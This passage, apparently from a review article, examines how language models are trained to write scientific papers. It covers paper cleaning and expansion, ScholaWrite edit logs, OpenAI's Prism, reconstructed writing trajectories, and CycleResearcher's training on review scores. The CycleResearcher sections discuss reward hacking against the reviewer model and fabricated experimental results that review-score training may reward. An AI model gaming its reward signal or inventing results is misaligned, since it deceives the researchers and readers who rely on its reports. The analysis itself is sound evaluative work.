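| Greatest distance from the beam spot | 1.5 cm across the beam, 2.5 cm along it | 1.5 across, 2.5 along, with no units | 1.5 mm across, 2.5 mm along |
| What the two pions come from | A K-short candidate | "A candidate", with no particle named | A different particle, the rho |
| Why the distance matters | Explained only in a later passage | Not explained | It excludes particles from later decays |

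The expansion adds an explanation that a small model might need, though a physicist would not, but it also adds two errors. The text had lost its units and the name of the particle during processing, and Qwen3-235B guessed both incorrectly. The distances are now ten times too small, and the particle it named, the rho, is much too heavy for the mass range given later in the passage. Qin and colleagues nevertheless list the explicit units among the improvements. One passage cannot establish how common such errors are, but a model that trains on this text learns the errors along with the explanation.

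Cleaning can also go wrong. In a badly scanned mathematics paper, most of the formulas had turned into scattered letters. When GPT-OSS-120B cleaned the text, it replaced some of the damaged parts with sentences such as "the solutions are the solutions of the corresponding equations". Qin and colleagues consider this cautious because the model did not invent the missing mathematics. But the passage still looks like a theorem and no longer has any content, so a model can learn from it only what theorems look like.

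### What the papers added

Papers that had only been filtered, up to L3, brought a negligible gain over the baseline, even on questions drawn from scientific literature. Cleaning raised the average test score by 0.38 percentage points, and adding expansion brought the total gain to 1.36 points. The gain from cleaning is small enough that chance could explain much of it. Qin and colleagues averaged each score over the last five saved versions of the model, which smooths out fluctuations within a run but doesn't measure how much two identical runs would differ.

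They call the failure of the filtered papers a "learnability gap". In their view, papers contain plenty of knowledge, but experts write for other experts and leave out steps and definitions that a model would need in order to learn from them. Taylor and colleagues had similarly argued, in their work on Galactica, that written explanations have "missing data" between the steps because people do some of their reasoning in their heads. The team added worked problems to Galactica's training text, along with a marker that prompted the model to write out its working. The largest version answered 41.3% of a set of mathematics questions correctly with the marker and 35.8% without it.

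Yet Galactica learned thousands of facts from papers that nobody had expanded. The two results are compatible because Galactica's largest version was 17 times the size of Qin and colleagues' larger model and was trained on its papers about four times over. Size mattered a great deal for Galactica, whose version with 1.3 billion parameters got only 20.5% of the equations right. Filtered papers may therefore be hard for small models to learn from but much easier for the far larger models that companies use today. Qin and colleagues did not test models of that size.

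The fully processed literature, books included, led to these gains over the baseline, in percentage points:

| | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 19 standard tests | +1.76 | +2.38 |
| Two tests made by Qin and colleagues | +5.60 | +8.40 |
| All 21 tests | +2.12 | +2.95 |

The larger model gained more, and its gains were still growing at the end of training. The gains varied a lot between subjects. The model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 38.8% to 45.8%, perhaps because medicine supplied 39% of the text from papers. Its scores fell slightly on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 1.4 points on GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. If papers taught general scientific reasoning, these two scores should have risen too. But the model improved by 6.1 points on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning puzzles, so the gains went beyond remembering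 medical facts.

In a separate comparison, the average score peaked when scientific text made up half of the training tokens. With only scientific text, the model's general reasoning got worse, although its scores on the team's own science tests kept rising.

Those two tests may have favored the science version because it trained on text from a model related to the one that wrote the questions. The tests consist of seven-option multiple-choice questions based on books and papers that the team kept out of training. Qwen3-32B wrote and checked the questions, and Qwen3-235B, from the same family, expanded the papers used for training. This overlap could explain some of the difference between the gains on these tests and those on the standard tests. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the questions also match the subject matter of the training text much better than the standard tests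 do.

### Knowledge is not the same as writing

All 21 tests measure knowledge, reasoning or reading comprehension. None requires a model to write an abstract, describe an experiment or decide how strong a claim its results support. For its own science questions, the team instructed Qwen3-32B to focus on general knowledge of the field rather than the methods or results of the particular study. A model could do well on the tests and still be unable to write a coherent methods section, and it could also have become better at writing without any of the tests detecting it.

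The training also gave the models little chance to learn how a paper fits together. A model can only connect passages that it processes together. Galactica processed 2,048 tokens at once, Gupta's training used 768, and the main runs in *Data Darwinism* used 4,096, while a cleaned but unexpanded paper in *Data Darwinism* averages about 8,200. The models therefore rarely processed a paper's introduction and conclusion together, and could learn little about whether the conclusion fulfilled the aims set out in the introduction. When Qin and colleagues raised the limit to 32,000 tokens, the average score eventually rose by 0.80 points, but this was again on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

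Cleaning also removes material that matters for writing. A model that writes papers has to learn which works authors cite and how, so Taylor and colleagues kept the citations in Galactica's training text, and Galactica learned to predict them. Deleting reference lists makes sense for a corpus meant to teach physics, because they teach a model little about the subject.

### The papers or the teacher?

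The largest gain in the results, from cleaned to expanded papers, might instead have come from Qwen3-235B's knowledge and its way of explaining things, with the papers serving mainly as prompts. Qwen3-235B is much stronger than the models that trained on its text, and small models often improve when they train on a stronger model's output, whatever the subject.

The teacher probably wrote a large share of the text. Expanded papers average about 20,500 tokens, two and a half times the average for papers that were only cleaned. The two groups contain different papers, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the teacher was told that the rewritten text would typically be longer.

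Qin and colleagues had two teacher models expand the same papers. Compared with the cleaned versions, expansion by GPT-OSS-120B raised the average score by 0.75 points, and expansion by Qwen3-235B raised it by 1.27. Because the papers were identical, the difference of 0.52 points must come from the teachers. The choice of teacher should not have mattered if the model had been learning only what the papers contain and both teachers had passed it on equally well.

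The remaining explanations are that Qwen3-235B added more knowledge of its own or that it was better at drawing out what was already in the papers. In the tau example, the teacher probably relied on its own knowledge of physics, because it explained the distance limit without seeing the later passage where the paper gives the reason. But when a teacher fills in the algebra between two equations, the paper determines where the argument starts and ends, and the teacher supplies only the steps between them.

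A better experiment would have the same teacher write the same amount of text without the papers, either by explaining the same topics from memory or by expanding ordinary web pages. The difference between what a model learned from that text and what it learned from the expanded papers would be a fair estimate of what the papers contributed. The baseline in *Data Darwinism* doesn't provide this comparison because its web pages were not expanded. For now, the best estimate of what a model learned from the papers alone is the 0.38 points gained from cleaning, although that step also used a teacher, which was instructed to add nothing.

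The same problem arises whenever a model fills in what papers leave out to make them better training data. For this reason, a ByteDance study that also uses added text includes a comparison with plain papers.

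## Can a model learn the writing process that finished papers leave out?

To teach a model how researchers write papers, a developer can record some of them at work or have another model read finished papers and guess how they were written. Recordings show what researchers actually did, but few researchers will let anyone log months of their typing. A model can reconstruct the writing process for millions of papers, but it has to invent the steps that the papers leave out.

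### Recording real writers

For *ScholaWrite*, Khanh Chi Le, Dongyeop Kang and colleagues at the University of Minnesota gave ten graduate students in computer science a browser extension that logged their writing in Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor. Each time a student released a key, the extension compared the visible text with the previous version and stored the difference. From November 2023 to February 2024, it collected 61,504 usable edits from five papers, all of which became preprints.

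Two members of the team then labelled every edit with one of 15 intentions, which they grouped under planning, implementation and revision. For example, they labelled a correction from "expct" to "aspect" as "fluency". On a sample of 1,000 edits, the agreement between the two annotators' labels had an F1 score of 0.71. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong labels.

Text production (turning ideas into full sentences) made up 57.4% of the edits, followed by improving clarity at 11.5% and noting down ideas at 7.0%. Idea organisation (choosing among ideas and putting them in order) made up only 0.5%, or 310 edits in four months. It also took up just 0.6% of the writing time, so its small share of edits isn't only because an outline takes fewer keystrokes than a paragraph. The students probably did most of it outside the editor. A model trained on these logs therefore gets very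 few examples of people deciding what a paper should argue, though it gets thousands of people typing sentences.

The logs also lack the research behind an edit. In one edit labelled "scientific accuracy", a writer changed a correlation from 0.78 to 0.68. The log contains both numbers but not the analysis that led to the change. Such corrections made up 0.7% of the edits. In four of the five projects, the extension also recorded only one of the three or four authors.

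The logs do capture well how often writers change what they are doing. None of this is visible in a finished paper, and little of it survives in a revision history. In 57% of working sessions, the writer had at least three different intentions. After producing text, writers turned to clarity 20% of the time, and after working on clarity, they went back to producing text 35% of the time. They also worked on clarity more than twice as often in the last third of a project as in the first third, in slightly shorter spells.

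### What models learned from the recordings

Le and colleagues fine-tuned several small models on 80% of the edits and tested them on the rest. In one test, the models predicted the writer's next intention from the current text. Fine-tuning raised the F1 score of BERT, an old and very small language model, from 0.04 to 0.64. GPT-5, which was not trained on the edits, scored 0.41. Llama 3.1 8B, which is larger than BERT, barely improved, from 0.12 to 0.13, perhaps because it trained on the data once, while BERT trained on it ten times.

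BERT's score is less impressive than it looks. If the test edits have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, a program that always answered "text production" would score about 0.42. The team also split the edits at random, so the training and test edits came from the same five papers, and often from the same few minutes of work. Holding back a whole paper for testing would have shown whether BERT had learned anything about writers in general.

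In another test, Llama received the current text and an intention, and had to produce the next version. Fine-tuning raised the similarity between its version and the writer's from 0.64 to 0.98, measured by how many characters differ. But a single edit changes very little, so a model can score highly by learning to copy the text almost unchanged.

In the most relevant test, Le and colleagues had Llama write by itself, with and without fine-tuning. The model started from the abstract of an award-winning paper, predicted an intention, revised the text to match, and repeated this for 100 rounds. Across four abstracts, the fine-tuned model used an average of 9.75 of the 15 kinds of intention, compared with 6.75 for the untuned model. The fine-tuned model also moved between planning, drafting and revising as the students had, while the untuned model tended to stay in one of these stages throughout.

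Fine-tuning made the text worse. Three graduate students who didn't know which model was which all found the untuned model's final text more fluent and coherent. They also thought its process looked more human, even though the fine-tuned model's sequence of intentions was closer to the students'. Only about 16 of the fine-tuned model's 100 revisions matched the intention it had generated beforehand, compared with 38 for the untuned model. Once, when the intention was to generate ideas, the fine-tuned model deleted the abstract. By round 51 of another run, it had produced the phrase "offering teachpreviously trained to a load more related information".

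So the model learned the order of the steps in writing but not how to do them well. The experiment was small, with five papers and a compressed version of an 8-billion-parameter model, and a stronger model might have kept its fluency. But the fine-tuning gave only a one-word or two-word label for why a writer made each change, and a bigger model would also lack any fuller explanation.

### What Prism could record

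A popular editor could collect far more than five papers. In January 2026, OpenAI released Prism, a free LaTeX editor with GPT-5.2 built in. It developed Prism from Crixet, an editor it had bought. Researchers can use Prism to draft and revise text, search for related work, turn whiteboard equations into LaTeX and edit with any number of co-authors, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (2026). OpenAI said at the launch that Prism needs human guidance and is not designed to do research independently, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI launches Prism, a new AI-powered workspace for scientific research*.

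Prism handles much of what ScholaWrite lacks. Researchers describe the changes they want, then click to keep or undo the LaTeX the model suggests. The assistant works with past drafts and revisions as well as the current text, according to OpenAI's product page, *Prism*. A later update added Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so that researchers could run code, analyse data and make figures without leaving the editor (Neowin, *OpenAI's Prism update adds Codex CLI for end-to-end research automation*). With that update, a log could in principle link a corrected correlation to the analysis that corrected it.

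OpenAI's *Troubleshooting and Getting Help in Prism* documents some of what the company keeps: a version history, backups made about every ten minutes, and logs held for a period after each request to improve the product. On whether it trains on users' data, OpenAI says that users have "full control" over whether their data help improve its models. It doesn't state the default setting there, which matters because many people never change one. OpenAI excludes business customers from training by default, according to its *how your data is used to improve model performance*, but Prism launched only for personal accounts.

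*Prism*, an essay in the newsletter Robots Cooking, argues that OpenAI built the Prism editor because it wanted "the process, not the product". The essay reasons that OpenAI could have downloaded papers from arXiv if it had only wanted those. An editor provides rarer data. When a researcher keeps one of the model's paragraphs and rewrites the next, OpenAI gets a judgement of both, which it could use for preference training. When a researcher rephrases a request, OpenAI can infer that the model misunderstood the first version.

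The essay gives a plausible account of what the data would be worth but no evidence of OpenAI's motive. The German technology site heise online also relied on inference in *Prism*, writing that one must assume OpenAI can view all content because the editor runs in the cloud. Even if OpenAI can view projects, it may not train on them, and none of the OpenAI pages cited here shows that it trained a model on Prism projects or logged individual keystrokes.

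Le, Kang and colleagues argue, without reference to Prism, that a writing assistant should learn from how people write a text as well as from the final version, because writers keep revisiting earlier decisions while a language model writes from left to right. Their experiment only weakly supports this argument, since the model that learned from the process wrote worse. Prism's records would be a better test because they could include the writer's requests and decisions as well as the edits.

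OpenAI may never run that test on them. In April 2026, less than three months after the launch, it decided to wind Prism down and moved the team of about ten people to Codex, according to Mint's *OpenAI lost 3 executives in one day as science division shuts down* (2026). OpenAI will close the editor on 1 January 2027 and then delete its data, according to the Japanese software site 窓の杜's *OpenAI、科学論文執筆環境「Prism」を2027年1月1日で終了* (2026). If OpenAI had built Prism mainly for its records, it probably wouldn't have given it up so quickly, unless it expected to get similar records from Codex.

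### Reconstructing the process from the paper

A team led by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used finished papers instead of recordings. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with the LaTeX source of arXiv papers from 2006 to January 2026. They removed reference lists, citation markers, figures, acknowledgements and appendices, but kept equations and tables. They also removed duplicates, defective papers and any paper that contained a question from their tests, which left 1.8 million papers.

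A teacher model then turned each paper into a writing trajectory, which is the paper's own text with a reconstructed request, plan and thinking added:

1. The teacher summarises each section separately.
2. From the title and the summaries, it infers a request of two or three sentences that could have led someone to write this paper.
3. It writes an overall plan in the voice of the author. The section summaries follow the plan as an outline.
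4. For each section, it reads the actual text, along with summaries of the other sections, and writes the thinking that might have come before it.
5. It reads the actual abstract and writes the thinking that might have come before that.

A program then puts the parts in order, with the abstract at the end, where an author would usually write it. It copies the sections and the abstract word for word.

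Imagine a short paper on whether duplicate sentences in the training text harm small translation models. (The real pipeline would reject it, because it requires at least three sections.) Section 1 describes ten training runs, five with duplicates and five without. Section 2 reports that removing duplicates raised the translation score by 1.2 points, except on long sentences. The teacher needs seven calls: two summaries, the request, the plan, two pieces of thinking for the sections and one for the abstract. The result looks like this:

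| Part | Content | Written by | Trained on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Write a paper that tests whether duplicates harm small translation models, using matched training runs | Teacher | No |
| Plan | Explain the comparison, then give the result and its limits; summaries of both sections | Teacher | Yes |
| Thinking | Readers may suspect luck, so explain early why there are five runs of each kind | Teacher | Yes |
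| Section 1 | The ten training runs | Authors | Yes |
| Thinking | Start with the gain, then admit that it disappears on long sentences | Teacher | Yes |
| Section 2 | The 1.2-point gain and the exception | Authors | Yes |
| Thinking | The abstract needs the question, the gain and the exception | Teacher | Yes |
| Abstract | A summary of the paper | Authors | Yes |

The model in training, called the student, can use the request to predict the later parts but isn't trained to predict the request itself, which makes sense because a user will normally supply it. The student is trained to predict everything else, including the invented thinking.

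The 1.2-point gain first appears in the plan, which includes a summary of section 2. The request contains no results, so the student has to predict the gain before reading about any training runs. Galactica had the same problem, but later in the text. Such examples might usefully teach a student to keep a paper consistent with its plan, but they also train it to plan around results it cannot know.

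Xu and colleagues produced the collection three times, using teacher models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. In each version, about 30 billion tokens of papers became 57 to 60 billion tokens of trajectories, and the median document grew from about 11,000 tokens to between 28,000 and 29,000. The student model could process about 65,000 tokens at once, enough to fit most trajectories in full. The program cut off the end of the longest ones, so the student never saw their abstracts.

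### PAW-Bench

To test academic writing, Xu and colleagues also built PAW-Bench, a set of 2,940 tasks based on 735 papers. The papers date from February to June 2026, later than any in the training data. GPT-5.5 wrote four tasks for each paper. In half the tasks, the model being tested receives the paper or an excerpt and must write something like an abstract, a critical review or an explanation of the method. In the other half, it receives a description of a situation and must write something like a research proposal or an outline for a literature review. No task requires a complete paper. The requested lengths range from 20 to 2,100 words, with a median of 1,000.

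GPT-5.5 also wrote a rubric and a checklist for each task. The rubric has four to six weighted qualities, and a judge model scores each from 1 to 10. The checklist has three to six pass-or-fail requirements, and ordinary code checks 59% of these.

One task asks for a one-sentence summary of at most 30 words, followed by exactly five bullet points of 12 to 22 words each. Its rubric gives 30% of the weight to faithfulness to the evidence, 25% to choosing the right contributions, 20% to compression, 15% to usefulness for the reader and 10% to terminology. If a judge gave an answer 8, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on these qualities, the weighted average would be 7.4, for a rubric score of 74 out of 100. A separate checklist covers the number of bullet points and their length.

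Faithfulness makes up 31% of the rubric on average for tasks that come with a paper, but only 6% for tasks that come without one. When there is no paper, the request contains the facts the model needs, but a model that adds facts of its own may lose few points. Half the tasks come without a paper, so a good score on PAW-Bench is better evidence of organised, appropriate prose than of accuracy.

### What the trajectories added

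The student in the main experiment was Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that Alibaba released in 2024. Xu and colleagues gave it continued pretraining on 50 billion tokens, 30 billion from trajectories and 20 billion from educational web pages. One control run replaced the trajectories with 30 billion tokens of plain papers, and another used only web pages. They then gave all the models, and a copy of the student without continued pretraining, the same fine-tuning on DeepWriting, an open collection of writing examples.

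The average in the first column covers PAW-Bench and three other writing tests, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The last column averages that score with the scores from two other judges, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro:

| Continued pretraining | Average writing score | PAW-Bench rubric | Average of three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.90 | 55.42 | 53.83 |
| Web pages only | 51.08 | 53.71 | 52.68 |
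| Plain papers | 52.12 | 57.51 | 54.37 |
| Trajectories, 4B teacher | 54.34 | 59.47 | 58.43 |
| Trajectories, 9B teacher | 53.48 | 59.34 | 56.29 |
| Trajectories, 27B teacher | 53.59 | 58.88 | 56.82 |

Training on plain papers raised the average by only 0.22 points, while training on trajectories raised it by 1.58 to 2.44. This difference suggests that the gain from trajectories didn't come only from training on more scientific text. Both runs used 30 billion tokens, but the teacher wrote about half of each trajectory, so the student trained on trajectories scored higher despite seeing only about half as much text by real authors.

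On PAW-Bench alone, plain papers did better, producing more than half of the gain that the trajectories produced, at least with GPT-5.5 as the judge. One would expect this if papers teach academic style and the added thinking helps with writing more generally. But the trajectories gave no clear improvement on the test that, of the four, comes closest to the length of a whole paper. It asks for texts of a specified length, up to more than ten thousand words. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, all three trajectory models scored slightly lower on it than the model without continued pretraining.

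A method that takes less compute had a much larger effect on PAW-Bench. Xu and colleagues also made fine-tuning examples from papers by having a model turn a passage into an answer, then write a request that the answer would satisfy. Replacing half of the 20,000 DeepWriting examples with these raised the PAW-Bench score from 55.42 to 63.73 without any continued pretraining. Adding trajectories from the 27B teacher raised it only to 64.13. Much of the jump probably came from the new examples' resemblance to the benchmark's tasks, and scores on two of the other writing tests fell. The trajectories still raised the average across all four tests by about 2 points.

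Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained on neither the trajectories nor the DeepWriting examples, scored 59.09 on PAW-Bench, about the same as the trajectory models. It did much worse than they did on the test of longer texts. The trajectories improved a model trained with one particular fine-tuning recipe, and part of that improvement made up for the recipe's weakness on academic tasks.

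### How far to trust the result

Xu and colleagues trained each model in the comparison only once, all with the same random seed, so they could not measure how much the scores would vary by chance. It is somewhat reassuring that all three trajectory models beat the plain-paper model by at least 1.36 points, while their own scores are within 0.86 points of each other. But all three comparisons rely on the same plain-paper run, and if that run scored low by chance, every gap is too large.

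All the judges are language models. Each scored every trajectory model above the plain-paper model, but the size of the gap varied. For the 4B teacher's trajectories, the difference in average writing score was 2.2 points with GPT-5.5 as the judge, 4.1 with Seed 2.0 Pro and 5.9 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the judges scored the same saved answers, so this spread comes entirely from the judges. About half the text in the trajectories also came from a language model, so the student may have picked up habits that other language models score highly but human readers don't like. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that only human judges can settle this.

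The student is also small and old. Larger models may already have learned to plan a text from other training, so trajectories might add less. But larger models might also learn more from the same data, as the larger model in *Data Darwinism* did from expanded papers.

The results also do not show any improvement in research ability. After a separate round of fine-tuning on reasoning problems, the trajectory models averaged between 45.66 and 46.82 on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, while the model without continued pretraining averaged 46.32. The trajectories therefore did little harm to the student's reasoning but did not clearly improve it. These tests had no plain-paper control.

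### Thinking written after the fact

The teacher model read each finished section before writing the reasoning that was supposed to lead to it. Xu and colleagues told it to reason like an author who is still planning, and required that every number, citation and claim in its reasoning be recoverable from the paper. This rule limits invention, but it also excludes the failed experiments and dropped arguments that the paper leaves out. The teacher can still write that it considered an alternative, but that alternative may not be one the authors tried.

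These trajectories are much tidier than the writing process recorded in the ScholaWrite logs. In a trajectory, the author plans once, thinks before each section, writes it correctly at the first attempt and never returns to it, whereas the students in ScholaWrite kept going back to sentences they had already written. A model trained on trajectories therefore has no examples of an author noticing that a paragraph doesn't work, or changing the plan after an unexpected result. Xu and colleagues describe their trajectories as a plausible process and accept that the authors' real thinking remains unknown.

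Invented thinking can still be useful, just as textbook solutions help students even though they usually leave out the author's false starts. The better scores suggest that the model learned from invented thinking to work out what a passage should achieve before writing it. For that purpose, the thinking has to fit the text that follows, but it doesn't have to be what the author really thought. The author's real thinking would matter much more if the model were supposed to learn how researchers recover from mistakes.

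Researchers could use the five ScholaWrite papers to check how realistic the reconstructions are. A teacher model could write trajectories for the finished preprints, and researchers could compare its plans with the notes and outlines the students typed. The sample would be tiny, but it would provide some evidence about a writing process that the teacher model otherwise has to guess.

### Why the smallest teacher did best

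As in *Data Darwinism*, the gain may have come more from the teacher than from the papers, and the plain-paper control cannot rule this out. But if the teacher's knowledge were the main cause, the 27B teacher should have produced the best student. The best student came from the 4B teacher, which is smaller than the student.

Xu and colleagues found that the three teachers wrote differently. The 4B teacher narrated its thinking, with words such as "imagine" and "tension". The 9B teacher often checked itself with "wait" and "okay". The 27B teacher wrote more formally and used "furthermore" and "ultimately" more often. Its text was also easier to predict than the 4B teacher's. The student's training loss, which is higher for less predictable text, was 1.374 with the 27B teacher and 1.453 with the 4B teacher. Less predictable text may leave a student more to learn, but unpredictability alone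 doesn't make good training data, since web pages had the highest loss, 1.953, and produced the worst writer.

The fine-tuning may also have favored the 4B teacher, if its conversational style was closer to that of the DeepWriting examples. Those examples come from a project that also reconstructed the thinking behind good answers, so a student trained on trajectories had already practised thinking before writing. Plain papers give a student no such practice, which could explain part of the gap between trajectories and plain papers.

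The ranking of the teachers may be due to chance, since each had only one run and they differ by less than a point on the main average and by only 0.59 points on PAW-Bench. Most of the 4B teacher's lead comes from two groups of general questions in another test, HelloBench. On Qasper, a test of question answering about research papers, the 27B teacher's student scored highest at 43.0, compared with 38.5 for the 4B teacher's student. Answering such questions probably depends more on knowledge than writing does, and a stronger teacher may well pass on more knowledge.

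The 4B teacher's success therefore weakens the explanation that a student writes better because a larger model has passed on more knowledge. It is much weaker evidence against the explanation that any competent teacher passes on a habit of planning. All three teachers belong to a model family released in 2026, well after the student, and even the smallest may be better at planning a text than the student was.

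Xu and colleagues could separate these explanations with one more control, in which they pair each paper with the thinking that the teacher wrote for a different paper and train another student on the result. The training data would contain all the same text, but the thinking would no longer lead to the sections that follow it. If the new student wrote just as well, the gain would have come from the teacher's general knowledge and style. If the gain disappeared, the original student must have learned from the connection between the thinking and the paper.

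## Does training on review scores teach a model to write better papers?

A model trained on finished papers, with or without reconstructed thinking, learns to imitate strong and weak papers alike. Review scores distinguish the two, so a developer can train a reward model on them and use it to improve a model that writes papers. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tried this with open models that are weak by today's standards, but it trained them to write whole papers and measured what several parts of the training contributed.

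### How the training works

Weng and colleagues call the writer CycleResearcher and the reward model CycleReviewer. They first trained CycleResearcher with supervised fine-tuning on Research-14k, a dataset of papers accepted at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2024, with 12,696 papers for training and 802 later ones for testing. In each example, the input is the list of works that a paper cites, with their abstracts. The target output is the paper's text interleaved with outlines that another model extracted from it, and averages about 28,000 tokens.

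The reference list helps the model a lot because it reveals much of the paper's topic, and the authors have already found and selected the relevant work. But, like the requests in the writing trajectories, it doesn't contain the paper's results.

CycleReviewer was trained on Review-5k, which has 4,991 papers from ICLR 2024 and more than 16,000 reviews. It writes several reviews of a paper, starting with the harshest, and averages their overall scores. Scores run from 1 to 10, and a 6 means the paper is close to acceptance.

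The two models then work in a loop:

1. CycleResearcher receives the reference list of a recent machine-learning paper, one of 4,152 in the collection, and writes three papers from it.
2. CycleReviewer scores all three.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring papers become a preference pair, and the third is dropped.
4. CycleResearcher goes through preference training on many such pairs.
5. The updated CycleResearcher writes new papers, and the process repeats.

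The loop depends on CycleReviewer ranking papers correctly. Weng and colleagues compared its scores with the average given by a paper's human reviewers, leaving one reviewer out. A single human reviewer was off by 1.16 points on average, and CycleReviewer was off by 0.92. Its error was about 21% lower by these figures, although the paper's abstract gives 26.89%. The comparison gives CycleReviewer an advantage because it averages several simulated scores, while each human gives only one.

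A later test is closer to what the loop requires. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepReview*, gave a 70-billion-parameter CycleReviewer pairs of ICLR 2024 papers. It picked the one that human reviewers had scored higher 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy may be higher in the loop because it used a larger version, and because the best and worst of three papers may be easier to tell apart than a random pair. But three attempts by one model at the same topic are probably more alike than two conference submissions, so many of the training pairs may label the worse paper as the better one.

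### The loss for one pair

Weng and colleagues trained on the pairs with SimPO, a method that Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in *SimPO* (2024). For each pair, it computes a number called the loss, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss smaller:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

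- $x$ is the request, here the reference list.
- $y_w$ is the better paper (the winner) and $y_l$ the worse one (the loser). $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are their lengths in tokens.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, writes paper $y$ in response to $x$. Dividing its logarithm by the length gives the average per token.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly a difference between the two averages counts.
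- $\gamma$ is the margin by which the better paper should lead.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose the average log-probability per token is -1.0 for the better paper and -1.2 for the worse one, or typical token probabilities of about 0.37 and 0.30. Multiplying by $\beta = 2$ gives -2.0 and -2.4, so the better paper leads by 0.4. Subtracting a margin of 0.5 leaves -0.1. The logistic function turns that into 0.475, and the loss is -log 0.475, or about 0.74. The model already gives the better paper a higher average, but the scaled lead is smaller than the margin. If training doubled the gap between the averages to 0.4, the loss would fall to about 0.55.

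The averaging matters because a long text almost always has a lower total probability than a short one. Meng and colleagues found that models trained without averaging wrote longer but worse answers. SimPO also needs less memory than direct preference optimisation, which compares the model with a frozen earlier copy of itself.

CycleReviewer's scores determine which paper in a pair is the winner but don't appear in the formula, so a pair with scores of 5.50 and 5.25 counts as much as a pair with 7 and 3.

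The loss also depends only on the gap between the two papers' averages. If both papers became less likely, with averages of -1.5 and -2.0, the loss would fall to about 0.47 even though the model had become worse at producing the better paper. Weng and colleagues therefore added a second term that rewards the model for making the better paper likely, regardless of how likely the worse one is.

This stage cut off everything after 18,000 tokens for the smallest model and after 10,000 for the two larger ones, which left out part of many papers. If the generated papers were as long as those in Research-14k, the larger models seldom trained on the results and conclusions at this stage.

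### What the scores showed

CycleReviewer gave these average scores, and accepted these shares of the papers:

| Papers | Average score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Published conference papers | 5.69 | All, by the real conferences |
| Preprints by human authors | 5.24 | 29.63% |
| CycleResearcher, 12B | 5.36 | 35.13% |
| CycleResearcher, 72B | 5.38 | 33.64% |
| CycleResearcher, 123B | 5.15 | 24.28% |
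| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 0% |

By this measure, the 12B model writes slightly better papers than researchers who post preprints. But CycleReviewer also supplied the training signal, so the model could have earned its high score without doing what the developer wanted, which is called reward hacking. Weng and colleagues checked for this by training a second reviewer on a held-out part of Review-5k. It gave the 12B model's papers 5.29, so the model had not merely exploited the quirks of one reviewer. However, the second reviewer started from the same base model and was trained on reviews from the same conference, so it probably shares many of the first one's weaknesses.

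The team also removed parts of the 12B model's training one at a time:

| Training | Average score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.36 | 35.14% |
| Without repeated rounds | 5.21 | 32.91% |
| Without any preference training | 5.12 | 29.80% |
| Without the second term in the loss | 4.91 | 12.03% |

The model scored 5.12 after fine-tuning on papers alone, and training on review scores added only 0.24 points. Preference training without the second term made the model worse overall, because it began to repeat itself and make serious errors. The comparison doesn't include a model without fine-tuning on papers, so it doesn't measure how much Research-14k contributed.

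Human reviewers gave the 12B model's papers lower scores than CycleReviewer did. Weng and colleagues had the model write up to 100 papers at a time and kept the one that CycleReviewer scored highest. The papers chosen from 100 averaged about 7.02, far above published conference papers. Three experts in language technology then gave ten papers selected this way an average of 4.8. Submissions to ICLR 2024 averaged 5.5, and accepted papers averaged 6.4.

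A paper can get a high score because it is good or because the reviewer overrated it, and choosing the highest-scoring of 100 selects for both. The gap of about 2.2 points suggests that overrating played a large part. The experts did rate the papers above those of The AI Scientist, which got 3.6. But they didn't rate any papers from the version without preference training, so there is no human evidence that training on review scores made the papers better.

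### Invented results

In these CycleResearcher papers, the model described experiments, made up all the results and then interpreted them. Weng and colleagues disclosed that they required this "to accelerate training".

Weng and colleagues ran real experiments for only one example. CycleResearcher planned a study of how neural networks generalise, and The AI Scientist's software, running on an OpenAI model, wrote and ran the code. This cost about 20 dollars and took six hours on one chip. Doing the same for three papers from each of the 4,152 reference lists would have cost about 250,000 dollars and taken 75,000 chip-hours. Weng and colleagues wanted to study ideas and writing, and planned to have human researchers run the experiments in later work.

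Fabricated results limit what a model can learn from review scores. Suppose CycleResearcher writes two papers about the same method. One reports a gain of six points on all five datasets, and the other reports a gain of one point on four of them and a failure on the fifth. A model trained on real reviews will probably score the first higher, which is reasonable when researchers have run the experiments. But CycleResearcher can report the larger gain just by writing a different number, so training can make it better at inventing impressive results. A useful check would have been whether the invented gains grew from one round to the next.

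Training on review scores can teach a model anything that a reviewer can judge from the text, such as how to state a problem clearly or make a table easy to read. It may also improve how the model plans experiments, since reviewers complain about missing baselines and ablations, and a plan that includes them is better even if nobody has carried it out. But a reviewer who sees only the text can't tell whether a reported result was measured or invented.

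The AI Scientist ran its experiments, but both CycleReviewer and the human experts gave its papers lower scores than CycleResearcher's papers, which had invented results. The AI Scientist's papers had other weaknesses, including an average of only 8.2 references, compared with 37.8 for CycleResearcher, which was given its references.

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with models that had not been specially trained as reviewers. They had an AI system write papers on the same topics as 100 human ICLR submissions, predicting its results instead of running experiments. An AI reviewer scored the AI paper higher in 66% of the pairs and the human paper higher in 26%. For the 15 pairs with the largest score differences, human judges preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. Because these pairs were extreme cases, they don't show how often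 AI and human reviewers disagree in general.

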